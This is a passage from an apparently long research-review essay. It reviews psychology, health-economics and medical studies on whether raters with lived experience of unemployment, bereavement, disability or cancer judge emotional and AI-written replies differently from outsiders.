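Ruttan and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first is the hot-cold empathy gap, which the economist George Loewenstein described in 1996. People who are not in a strong emotional or bodily state underestimate how much such a state affects behavior. Dieters who have just eaten, for example, underestimate how much hunger will affect what they eat. The gap also applies to a person's own past. Someone who got divorced ten years ago can remember what happened and that it was the worst year of their life, but they can't call up the feeling itself, so they judge the divorce by how manageable it feels now.

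The second part is the knowledge of having got through it. People tend to rate a task as easier once they have completed it. Someone who can't feel how bad unemployment was, but knows that they found a job in the end, may conclude that it isn't so hard to overcome and that a person who gives up has less excuse. Consistent with this, the formerly unemployed people in the third study rated unemployment as the least difficult to overcome, and that rating statistically accounted for part of their lower compassion. But faded memory would also make unemployment look easier, and none of the five studies separates the two effects.

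This distinction affects which raters the findings apply to. People rarely "complete" a bereavement or a lasting condition the way they complete a test. If the effect comes mostly from knowing that one got through it, it should be weaker for bereaved or disabled raters than for people who lost a job and found another. The studies also looked almost entirely at people who had coped with the hardship. In the bullying study, the 46 former targets who had fought back seemed somewhat more forgiving of the violent student, but Ruttan and colleagues thought the group was too small to support a conclusion. A rater who found a new job within a month may be harder on a struggling user than one who took two years and had a breakdown during the search.

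Campbell, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Too Much Experience*, found a related effect from repetition, which they call desensitization. Participants who repeatedly encountered the same image, joke or noise reacted to it less strongly over time, and then predicted that people encountering it for the first time would react less strongly too. Duke University's *Experience Doesn't Always Make You an Expert* (2014) describes one of the five experiments, in which one group repeatedly saw a photo of Lady Gaga in a leather outfit and another repeatedly saw her dressed in crime scene tape. Each group expected newcomers to be less shocked by the photo it had seen most often. In another experiment, people copied out a joke either once or five times, and those who had copied it five times expected others to find it less funny.

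Seeing a photo again and again is much more like rating messages than like losing a husband. A rater who reads 300 messages about bereavement in a month may come to find the last one unremarkable, and may forget that the loss is new to the user. This would also apply to outside and professional raters, so lived experience doesn't protect against it and may not be its main cause.

### Later work on money and on distress at work

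Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Ruttan and colleagues' five studies. The closest later work found similar patterns with different groups and methods.

Koo, Piff and Shariff (2022), in *If I Could Do It, So Can They*, compared rich Americans who had grown up with less money with those born rich. The study surveyed 1,032 people, according to the farming news site Ohio Ag Connection. Those who had become rich thought it was less difficult to improve one's position, and people who thought so tended to feel less empathy for the poor. As in the bullying study, other Americans expected the opposite. The participants were judging the poor as a group rather than one person who had failed, and they had gone from hardship to wealth, which is far more flattering than finding another job.

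Livne-Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo (2024) studied distress at work in *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers*, and asked both the people who gave support and those who received it. In Santa Clara University's *Distressed At Work?*, Jazaieri explains that colleagues who had been through similar distress thought they were helping, but the people they were trying to help often disagreed. These colleagues tended to turn the conversation to their own past or play the problem down. Colleagues who had been through a different kind of distress stayed more focused on the person in front of them. Jazaieri imagines someone who has just lost their job and confides in a colleague laid off the year before. The colleague talks about having had to move house and change their child's school, which gives the listener two more things to worry about.

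Raters do not write the reply, so they cannot use it to talk about themselves. But they might approve of a reply that plays the problem down if it matches how they now see their own past, and they may be confident in their choice. *How personal experience of adversity influences our feelings of compassion towards others* (Young, 2019) summarizes later experiments by Lim and DeSteno, in which people who had been through more hardship believed more strongly that they could make a difference to others who were suffering. Jazaieri's account is a reason to check such confidence against what the person receiving the help says.

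### A prediction for AI replies

Suppose a user writes that they lost their job eight months ago, have stopped applying and spend most days in bed. A gentle AI reply tells them that their exhaustion makes sense and asks what their days are like. A firmer one acknowledges the exhaustion in a sentence, then urges them to send one application tomorrow morning. If Ruttan and colleagues' explanation is right, formerly unemployed raters should choose the firmer reply more often than raters who have never been unemployed, and currently unemployed raters should choose it least.

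The test would be much stricter with a second message, from a user who lost their job at the same time as the first and feels just as low, but still applies for two jobs a day. If formerly unemployed raters favor the firmer reply because they are impatient with people who fail to cope, then for this second message they should favor it no more than other raters do, and perhaps less. If they favored it more for both messages, impatience would be a poor explanation. They might have learned from their own search that a push helps, or they might just like direct replies.

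Researchers would also need to ask each rater how hard it is to overcome unemployment, then check whether those who call it easier choose the firmer reply more often. Even if they did, that would not prove them wrong. Ruttan and colleagues point out that people who have come through an ordeal are often right about what is possible, as when someone experienced in cold-water plunges tells newcomers that they will manage the cold.

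If the prediction held, a developer could try changing the rating guidelines before changing the rater pool. Ruttan and colleagues suggest, as an untested idea for future research, that a counselor who has overcome addiction might judge a patient's lapse more fairly by thinking of how many people relapse instead of their own recovery. The guidelines could similarly tell raters how long people typically take to find work and ask them to keep that in mind when they choose.

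## Tests of whether shared experience helps people read others' feelings

To judge a reply to a grieving user, raters need some idea of what that user feels. Widowed raters might understand this better than other raters, even if they are no more compassionate. Psychologists have tested whether shared experience helps people read others' feelings, though they used videos of people talking rather than messages to a chatbot. Most of these tests found no advantage, and one set of studies found the opposite.

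### How researchers score a guess

Empathic accuracy is how closely someone's guess about another person's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. The psychologist Hall describes a standard way to measure it, which Ickes and colleagues introduced in 1990. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, reports what they were thinking and feeling during the conversation, and guesses what the other person was. Judges score how similar each guess is to the other person's report.

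A simpler method compares a person's ratings of their own feelings with a rater's guesses. Suppose a widower rates his sadness at 5 out of 6, his guilt at 6 and his relief at 2, and a rater who reads his message guesses 6, 2 and 0. The guesses are off by 1, 4 and 2 points, for a total error of 7, most of it from underestimating his guilt.

Both methods treat the person's own report as the right answer. People can misread their own feelings or hide them. A widower, for example, may not want to admit that he feels relieved. But an observer who disagrees with him has even less evidence of what he feels.

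### New mothers judged by other women

In 2010, Hodges and colleagues published a direct test of shared experience. They showed videos of 20 new mothers to 60 other women. Of these viewers, 20 had never been mothers, 20 were pregnant with their first child, and 20 had just had their first baby.

The viewers who had just given birth were no more accurate than the others about the mothers' thoughts and feelings, and they projected their own experiences onto the women in the videos. But viewers whose experience was closer to the mothers' expressed more concern for them, and when the mothers saw the viewers' responses, they perceived more empathy in those from women with closer experience.

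The accuracy result is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because each group had 20 women. With groups that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) also point out in *Different faces of empathy* that Hodges and colleagues did not set their criteria for accuracy in advance.

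Women without children may have kept up because they already knew a lot about new mothers in general. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis and colleagues (2012) asked 161 people to infer new mothers' thoughts. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were more accurate, particularly when the mother's thoughts were stereotypical too. An outside rater could similarly read a widower well if he misses his wife at dinner, but badly if he is relieved that her illness is over. If experience helps at all, it may help most with the relieved widower, but only if the rater doesn't assume that he feels what they felt.

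The finding that mothers felt better understood is more relevant to choosing who writes a reply than to choosing who rates it. It also conflicts with the later research by Livne-Tarandach and colleagues on distress at work, in which people often felt poorly supported by coworkers who had been through something similar.

### Lower accuracy about painful experiences

Israelashvili and colleagues expected shared experience to help people read others' feelings. In four studies, about 800 Americans recruited online watched young women talk about something painful, such as a parent's illness, a cheating partner or a fight with a parent. Participants rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, including anger, sadness and guilt, and said how familiar they were with the kind of experience she described. The researchers then compared the emotion ratings with the woman's own.

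In all four studies, people who reported more familiarity were less accurate. Across the studies, a person one standard deviation above the average in familiarity was about 0.37 standard deviations below the average in accuracy. But when asked in the last two studies, 77% and 81% of participants said that people who had been through something similar would understand better.

The fourth study tested distress as an explanation. Participants who were more familiar with the experiences felt more distressed by the videos, and more distressed participants tended to be less accurate. Those with more familiarity also felt more concern for the woman, which was linked to slightly better accuracy, but the link with distress was stronger. For example, someone whose own mother was seriously ill may spend part of the video thinking about their mother instead of the woman.

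This evidence weakens the case for experienced raters less than it seems to. The familiarity question gave as examples that the experience "has happened to me, or to someone I know", so people could score high without having lived through it themselves. The researchers also averaged each person's familiarity and accuracy across all the videos. The results therefore show that people who found the stories more familiar overall were less accurate overall, but not that a participant with a sick parent was worse at judging the woman with a sick parent than at judging the others.

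Participants also rated their familiarity, their distress and their guesses on the same scale from 0 to 6. People who tend to pick high numbers would therefore score high on familiarity and distress and low on accuracy. In the last two studies, the pattern remained after Israelashvili and colleagues excluded people who rushed or failed both attention checks, but those exclusions would not remove careful participants who favor the top of the scale.

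In the second study, half the participants first rated how they would feel in the woman's situation. They were then slightly less accurate than the other half about how she felt, by roughly a tenth of a point per emotion. Asking a widow what she would have wanted to read is a good way to learn about her, but asking it first may make her less accurate about what a particular user feels.

Other experiments show that being in the same situation can help a great deal. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) asked people to guess a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. Some watched the stranger's face, while others looked at the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were substantially more accurate, partly because people react to the same picture more similarly than they expect, so their own reaction was a good guide. Bereaved people, unlike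 these viewers, have not experienced exactly the same thing. How well a widowed rater's own reaction can guide them depends on how much bereaved people's reactions vary, which these experiments did not measure.

### Imagining someone's view or asking for it

Developers who can't recruit widowed raters might tell outside raters to imagine that they are the user. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this kind of instruction in 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants mostly tried to read strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or to spot fake smiles and lies. Those told to take the other person's perspective tried harder to do so, but they were slightly less accurate overall than those who weren't. The instruction also didn't help people predict the preferences of partners, friends or strangers.

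The last experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

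| What the predicting partner did first | Correlation with the real answers | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 0.65 and 0.66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

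Asking was bound to help, since the partners discussed the same statements they were about to predict. More surprisingly, people could barely tell how well they had done. Those who had imagined their partner's day thought they had got more than three times as many answers exactly right as they actually had, and they were about as confident as people who had asked. So a rater's confidence that they know how a user feels is a poor reason to trust their label.

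These opinions were about everyday matters, and the couples were not in distress. But raters' version of this task is harder, because they have never met the user and usually can't ask them anything.

### Matched raters and language models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, studied written text rather than videos. They asked 123 American social media users to submit posts they had written in the past year, 729 in all, and to tick every emotion each post expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". The researchers then compared these first-party labels, given by the writers themselves, with third-party labels, given by anyone else. Three of the raters for each post matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labeled the posts.

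Li and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the emotions a rater ticked that the author had also ticked. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the rater found. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an author ticks grief, love, gratitude and relief for a post about a funeral, and a rater ticks grief and sadness. One of the rater's two emotions is right, so precision is 0.5. The rater found one of the author's four, so recall is 0.25. F1 is 0.33. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0. Li and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each emotion and averaged the results, so a rare emotion such as grief counted as much as a common one such as joy.

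| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters matched to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Unmatched raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three groups did badly. For at least half of the posts, the unmatched raters' majority vote included none of the emotions the author had chosen. Some errors confused similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, but merging the 28 options into seven broad categories raised F1 only to 0.47 for matched raters, 0.45 for unmatched raters and 0.54 for the models.

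Matching helped slightly. When Li and colleagues scored raters individually instead of by majority vote, matched raters averaged 0.30 and unmatched raters averaged 0.28. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023), but it is far smaller than the gap between either group and the authors.

The models scored higher than the matched raters only because they ticked more emotions and so had better recall. They were no more precise. For grief and sadness, the matched raters did about as well as the models or better. This result is the most relevant to replies to the bereaved, but it is probably based on few posts, since people mostly shared positive ones.

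The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on people's accounts of emotional events in their lives. The stronger models matched or beat human readers on some tasks, but were weaker at recognizing positive emotions and at explaining how the person saw the situation. A developer who replaces outside raters with a model may therefore lose little accuracy in identifying users' emotions but still get a poor explanation of why users feel them.

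Li and colleagues matched people by demographics, so their study can't show whether lived experience helps. A 35-year-old woman who has just lost her husband would match a married woman of the same age and race but not a 58-year-old widower, who may know far more about what she is feeling. The small benefit of matching could come from shared slang, similar lives or knowing how people one's own age post online. Researchers could instead match raters to writers by the event in the post. That would still test only who reads the message best, and a rater who correctly identifies grief can still choose the worse reply to it.

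### Asking the person who wrote the message

Outside readers can misjudge a writer's feelings even when the message seems clear. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes an experiment in which someone wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer was proud. The readers also assumed the writer felt little control over the situation. A rater who has arranged a funeral might recognize the pride, or might remember only their own exhaustion.

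Some errors are systematic. In Sun and colleagues' study, readers rated negative emotions as slightly weaker than the people who had lived through the events did, and tended to overestimate how urgent the events were. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which studied customer service chats, outside annotators sometimes labeled a message neutral when the person who wrote it reported being annoyed. If raters miss a user's irritation, they may see no problem with the reply that caused it.

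These errors can carry over into the models developers train. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) reports that models trained on outside observers' labels were worse at predicting speakers' own reports than at predicting observers' labels. The models did much better on speech about things that seemed to matter personally to the speaker. The gap may therefore be smaller for a message about a partner's death than for small talk.

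Li and colleagues suggest collecting feedback and explanations from the people who wrote the texts. For a chatbot, this would mean asking the widower whether he felt understood and which reply he would rather have received. His answer would replace a rater's guess about his feelings, whether or not the rater had been widowed. It would not show which reply was better for him in the long run.

Asking one user how they feel also wouldn't help much in judging the next user's feelings. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment, people who had asked about half the statements became more accurate only on that half, though the researchers had deliberately chosen unrelated statements. Grieving people's reactions probably have more in common, but a developer would need answers from many users to find out what they share, and collecting those is harder than hiring raters.

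## Surveys of people living with loss, illness or disability and people imagining it

Decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human ratings, researchers asked bereaved people which remarks had comforted them and asked patients how good life with their condition was. They put similar questions to people who could only imagine those situations. The two groups mostly agree about what to say to someone who is grieving, but people who imagine an illness or disability often think it is worse than the people who have it do. Almost none of this research involved AI replies.

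### Remarks that help the bereaved

Lehman, Ellard and Wortman (1986), in *Social Support for the Bereaved*, asked 94 people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash years earlier how others had tried to support them. The help they mentioned most often was contact with someone who had been through something similar and chances to express their feelings. The most common unhelpful responses were advice and encouragement to recover. The researchers then asked a comparison group of 100 people what they would say or do for a bereaved person, and most of their answers were things the bereaved had found helpful.

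Outsiders mostly knew what to say. Lehman and colleagues suggested that people fail in practice because meeting a bereaved person makes them tense. Raters don't meet the person, so an outside rater might recognize a good reply even if they would say something clumsy face to face. But choosing between two replies that both sound kind is harder than naming a kind thing to do.

Rack and colleagues (2008) had 105 bereaved young adults evaluate types of comforting message, which is closer to a rater's task. *Consoling the Bereaved* (Calderwood and Alberton, 2022) reports that the participants ranked advice and attempts to minimize their feelings as generally unhelpful, and preferred expressions of care, presence and willingness to listen. Researchers call such messages person-centered because they acknowledge the person's feelings and point of view. A highly person-centered message would be "Of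 course the evenings are hard, that was your time together," as opposed to "You should keep busy."

Making a message more person-centered may make little difference beyond a certain point. *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance* describes two experiments on messages about a parent's death, in which people found moderately person-centered messages about as effective as highly person-centered ones. Both replies to the widower might be past that point, in which case these findings would be little help in judging which is better.

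People imagining a loss give similar answers. In *Helpful and Unhelpful Comments After Suicide, Homicide, Accident, or Natural Death* (1992), 141 college students rated 30 remarks to a bereaved person. They rated offers to help or listen as most helpful, whatever the cause of death. But in *Relationships between Bereavement Support Strategies and Empathy Dimensions*, Rajić, Genc and Batić-Očovaj (2023) asked 271 people how they would console someone and found only a slight preference for person-centered messages. Those inclined to use such messages also tended somewhat to minimize the bereaved person's feelings.

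In the most direct comparison, 30 adults who had lost a parent in adolescence and 30 potential supporters without that loss rated the same supportive remarks. Their ratings differed little. But with groups this small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a moderate one.

### Mistakes outsiders make about grief

People can agree about broad types of message and still misjudge particular ones. Calderwood and Alberton interviewed 20 parents whose child had died and 11 service providers in Windsor, Ontario. All of them mentioned insensitive remarks. People had told parents that "God wanted another angel", that they could have another baby, or that they should be better after six months.

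The researchers then looked for the same ideas in 170 Hallmark sympathy cards. Only 12 gave advice or told the reader what to do or expect, but only six acknowledged that grief takes a long time. Others said better times would come "in the days ahead" or even "tomorrow". An outside rater who has absorbed this idea of grief might reject a bossy reply but still approve one that promises peace too soon.

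Reactions to religious remarks are harder to interpret. In *Does God Matter?*, 312 students imagined that a grandparent had died. According to Calderwood and Alberton, some kinds of religious content improved a comforting message or at least did no harm. The bereaved parents objected to several religious remarks. This difference may have nothing to do with experience of bereavement, since a grandparent's death is very different from a child's, and the two groups may also have differed in their faith.

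Bereaved people can also misjudge one another. Lehman's participants valued contact with people like themselves, but one remark the Ontario parents resented was "I know what you're going through 'cause I lost my mother". *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* (Finucane, Canny and colleagues, 2024) found that insensitive comments on unmoderated forums upset some users. Many of the people posting there were presumably grieving too. A developer recruiting raters for replies to bereaved parents might therefore need people who have lost a child, not just any relative.

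These findings seem to favor the question about the widower's evenings over the list of resources. However, that list includes a support group, which offers the contact with similar people that Lehman's participants valued most. The Ontario parents also called their local group invaluable. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an SMS‐Based Brief Contact Intervention*, people bereaved by suicide particularly valued practical information about funerals, coroners and money. A guideline to mark down all advice would penalize such help as well as comments like "get over it".

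The support bereaved people need also depends on how long ago the death was. Goss, Barawi and colleagues (2026), in *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, surveyed 711 people in the UK who had lost someone during the COVID-19 pandemic, and followed some of them for about two years. Their need for support generally fell, but it persisted among those with signs of prolonged grief disorder, a condition in which intense grief does not ease. Of the 185 people who answered the last survey, 53 scored above the cutoff for the disorder. So two raters widowed in the same month may be in very different states two years later.

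### Bereaved people and AI

No published study appears to have asked bereaved people to rate AI condolences or choose between AI replies to a message about grief. The nearest research concerns "griefbots", which imitate the dead person. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) describes bereaved people trying such systems. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?*, the 16 volunteers were "largely positive", but the researchers had recruited people who were open to the idea. A widow's opinion of a chatbot that imitates her husband is also weak evidence of how she would judge a stranger's condolences.

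Surveys of the general public measure whether people find griefbots acceptable, which is a different question again. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people in Guangdong, China, for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*. Most saw both comfort and danger in the technology, and their approval depended on who would use it and how. The researchers did not require experience of bereavement, but 23 of the 25 had it, so a sample of the public is a poor substitute for a group of raters without that experience.

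Findings about human condolences may not carry over to AI, because readers may react to the source as well as the words. One participant in the text-message trial withdrew after finding the messages "clearly an automated response", although others felt the same messages validated their experience. Researchers studying what bereaved people think of AI condolences would have to tell them that an AI wrote the text, because chatbot users know this when they read a reply.

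### Putting a number on a health state

Health economists have compared how patients and the public judge states of health more systematically, because many health systems use these judgments to decide which treatments to fund. They give each state a value on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. States that people consider worse than death get negative values.

One way to find the value is a time trade-off question. A researcher might ask someone to imagine living for ten more years on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood because the kidneys have failed, and then dying. Alternatively, the person could live for a shorter time in full health. The researcher varies the shorter time until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at six years, the value of life on dialysis is:

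6 / 10 = 0.6

Someone who would give up only one of ten years to live the rest in full health values life with the condition at 0.9. Economists multiply this value by the number of years to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years at 0.6 count as six QALYs. In other methods, people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure, or rate the condition by marking a point on a line.

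Patients can answer from experience, while the public usually works from a short written description. In an early study, Sackett and Torrance (1978) found that the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. These values imply that, facing ten years on dialysis, the public would give up about six of those years for full health and patients would give up about four and a half.

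The wider evidence is less consistent. A meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006), *A Meta-Analysis Demonstrates No Significant Differences Between Patient and Population Preferences*, found no significant difference between the values patients and the public give to health states, but another by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, concluded that patients give higher values. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because in some studies patients value their own health as it is, while in others they value the same written description that the public reads, which may not fit them. Averages across many conditions can also hide a large gap for one of them. A developer shouldn't assume that every group of patients sees its condition more favorably than outsiders do.

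### Disabled people's lives as they and doctors see them

In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. The researchers called this a paradox because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are bad. Some of those who gave lower ratings spoke of pain, fatigue and loss of control over their bodies.

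Professional training doesn't necessarily bring doctors closer to their patients' view of life with a disability. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 US doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* and found that 82.4% believed people with a significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without one.

The doctors could still be right, because a person can have a good life that would be better without constant pain, and the survey did not compare the doctors' answers with those of their own patients. But a doctor who applies the general belief to each patient will often be mistaken. If that doctor worked as a professional rater, they might see a despairing reply to a newly disabled user as realistic.

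### Explanations for the gap

One explanation is that people adapt by learning new skills, changing their routines and finding other things to enjoy, and that outsiders underestimate how much this helps. Riis and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded their mood several times a day on handheld computers. The patients' mood was about as good as the healthy group's, though healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable. Because the patients reported how they felt at the time, faulty memory can't explain the result.

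People do not always adapt fully to a loss, even after several years. *Long-Term Effects of Losing a Spouse or Child* (Lehman, Wortman and Williams, 1987) compared people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier with similar people who had not been bereaved. Many bereaved spouses were still distressed, and the evidence suggested that this was a normal response, not a failure to cope. Outsiders may therefore expect too little recovery from people with a disability and too much from people who have lost a spouse.

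A second explanation is that people who imagine a condition focus too narrowly on it. Someone picturing dialysis thinks of needles and machines, and forgets that a patient still watches football and sees their family. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2005) tested both explanations. People rated life with a disability more highly after thinking about how people adapt, but not after exercises that drew their attention to the rest of life. This favors the adaptation explanation, at least for the exercises tested.

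The gap could also come partly from how people use the scale. A man who has spent months on a ward with sicker patients may rate his health 7 out of 10, where he would once have rated it 4, without feeling any better. Time trade-off questions reduce this problem by asking how many years of life he would give up to be in full health, but his idea of "full health" may have changed too. If patients and outsiders differ only in how they use numbers, they may still choose the same AI reply.

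Responses from people whose condition has ended complicate all three explanations. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith and colleagues, 2006) studied current and former patients with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a bag on the abdomen. People whose colostomy had been reversed placed a lower value on life with a colostomy than people who still had one. If former patients had kept what they learned, they should have agreed with current patients. As with unemployment, a developer who combined ratings from current and former patients could hide a real difference between them.

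### Whose values should guide health spending

If patients and the public disagree, a health system has to decide whose values to use. Supporters of using the public's values argue that taxpayers fund the system and that anyone may become ill. Members of the public can also weigh conditions against one another without a personal stake in any of them. In 1996, an expert panel convened by the US Public Health Service recommended the public's values for these reasons, and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also uses them. Sweden's agency for drug reimbursement has preferred the values of people who have the condition.

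Supporters of using patients' values argue that patients know what they are valuing. If the public wrongly imagines that life with a disability is barely worth living, a system that uses the public's values will treat disabled people's lives as worth less. Supporters of public values reply that patients may have adapted by lowering their hopes, so their answers could hide a real loss. Barnes's objection to dismissing disabled people's testimony as mere adaptation applies to this reply. In *The Role of Adaptation to Disability and Disease in Health State Valuation*, Menzel and colleagues (2002) take a middle position by separating kinds of adaptation. They treat learning new skills as a reason to trust a patient's higher value, but forgetting what full health was like as a reason to doubt it.

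Using patients' values does not always benefit patients. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.8:

| Treatment | QALYs gained, using the public's value | QALYs gained, using patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years | 5 | 2 |
| Adds ten years of life with the condition | 5 | 8 |

Patients' values make it more worthwhile to keep people with the condition alive, but less worthwhile to cure them.

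As a compromise, Brazier and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Should Patients Have a Greater Role in Valuing Health States?* that the public should still be asked, but only after being told more about what patients experience. Developers could similarly give outside raters patients' accounts to read before they judge replies. The argument about taxpayers is much less relevant to chatbots, because a reply to one patient takes nothing from a shared budget. The reply mainly affects the user who reads it, which strengthens the case for asking people in that user's position.

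### Pitying and upbeat replies

The gap in health values could affect preference labels, though no study described here has tested this. Suppose a user writes that they have just learned they will need dialysis. An AI could respond with pity, saying that this must feel like the end of the life they knew, or it could say cheerfully that many people on dialysis still work, travel and enjoy themselves. Outside raters who think life on dialysis is terrible may find the pitying reply honest and the cheerful one glib, while long-term patients may find the pitying reply insulting and the cheerful one true.

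But patients who know that the upbeat reply is accurate may still misjudge when to say it, because the user has only just heard the news and has not yet adapted. In *Grief reaction, depression, anxiety, and coping of relatives after palliative patients' death*, a study in Thailand, a bereaved relative described being angry at hearing "cheer up!" and wanting people to ask "Are you OK?" instead. Positive language doesn't always offend. In CAPC's *A Sentiment-Based Comparison of AI and Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Palliative Care*, most cancer patients preferred the AI statements, which were uniformly positive, to those of doctors. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) found that both people and language models struggle to get the tone right in conversations about grief, but it used an automatic classifier, not bereaved readers, to analyze the generated replies.

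A developer could ask raters two separate questions, first whether a reply describes life on dialysis accurately, and then whether it is the right thing to say to someone who heard the news today. Long-term patients are well placed to answer the first question. For the second, the developer would also want people who started dialysis recently and still remember what they could take in during the first week.

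## Cancer patients, other patients and doctors rating the same medical answers

In a few studies, patients and doctors have rated the same AI answers to medical questions. These studies resemble chatbot training much more closely than the surveys on condolences or life with an illness do. However, the first well-known study of AI answers to medical questions had only health professionals as judges.

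For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit medical forum, each with a verified doctor's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who did not know who had written each reply preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated empathy from 1 to 5, giving the chatbot's replies an average of 3.65 and the doctors' 2.15. The chatbot's replies were about four times as long, but the judges still preferred them 62% of the time over the longest quarter of the doctors' replies. The judges were coauthors of the paper, and Ayers and colleagues warned that patients might judge empathy differently.

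*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot more empathetic than the professionals. The pooled results imply a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply will seem more empathetic than a professional's. But none of the raters had asked the questions themselves. Howcroft and colleagues call them proxies and treat this as a weakness, because earlier research found that professionals and patients rate empathy differently. Only four of the 15 studies used patients as raters. Even a cancer patient, who has lived experience of the illness, is a proxy in this sense when she rates a reply to another cancer patient.

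### People with cancer rating answers about cancer

For *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues had six cancer specialists rate replies to 200 questions from the same forum, with three specialists scoring each reply. The specialists rated the replies of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the most empathetic. The researchers named the lack of patient raters as a limitation.

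They then recruited some. Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, a paper in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, surveyed 45 people at a cancer center who had cancer or had had it in the past. Each person received 10 of 100 questions drawn from the earlier collection. For each question they read one doctor's reply and three replies from versions of Claude, in random order and without knowing who had written which, and scored the empathy of each from 1 to 5. The specialists had already scored two of these four sets of replies:

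| Raters | Doctors' replies | Claude V1's replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 2.01 | 3.35 | 1.34 |
| Cancer specialists | 2.24 | 3.51 | 1.27 |

The people with cancer scored both sets of replies lower than the specialists did, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But they preferred Claude's replies by almost exactly the same margin. A shift that lowers scores without changing their order mostly disappears when the scores are converted to preference labels.

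Chen and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors may care about different parts of a message. Different priorities should lead the two groups to prefer different replies, but their average preferences didn't differ, which gives this idea little support. The groups may still have disagreed about individual replies, since their scores were only moderately correlated. But only three specialists and four or five patients scored each reply, so chance alone would weaken the correlation.

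The patients may also have scored Claude V1's reply lower than the specialists did because they saw it next to better replies. They read it alongside two replies from a later version, which they scored 3.72 and 4.11. The specialists had seen it next to replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they found less empathetic than Claude's.

The two groups may also have given similar scores because they used the same definition of empathy. Chen and colleagues told the patients to base their scores on whether the reply shared the person's feelings and whether it showed an understanding of their point of view, the same two components the specialists had scored. The groups might have differed more if people had used their own idea of empathy.

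The study is also small and narrow. The researchers planned to recruit 200 people, but stopped at 45 when an interim analysis showed a clear difference between the chatbots and the doctors. Stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate the difference. Of the 45, 40 were white, 33 were men and 32 were over 65, so the results are weak evidence of how a young woman with breast cancer would rate the same replies. Because the researchers assigned questions at random, a man treated for prostate cancer could have rated an answer about leukemia. The Claude versions are from 2023 and long out of date.

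The researchers did not record who had cancer at the time and who had recovered, and this is the most serious gap for the question of lived experience. As with unemployment and colostomies, an average across both groups could hide a real difference between them.

The questions were also mostly medical. The researchers chose ones that mentioned a cancer diagnosis and gave clinical details such as symptoms or test results. Someone asking what a scan means may be frightened, but they want information as well as comfort, so these replies differ from a reply to the widower about his evenings.

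### Hospital patients and harmful advice

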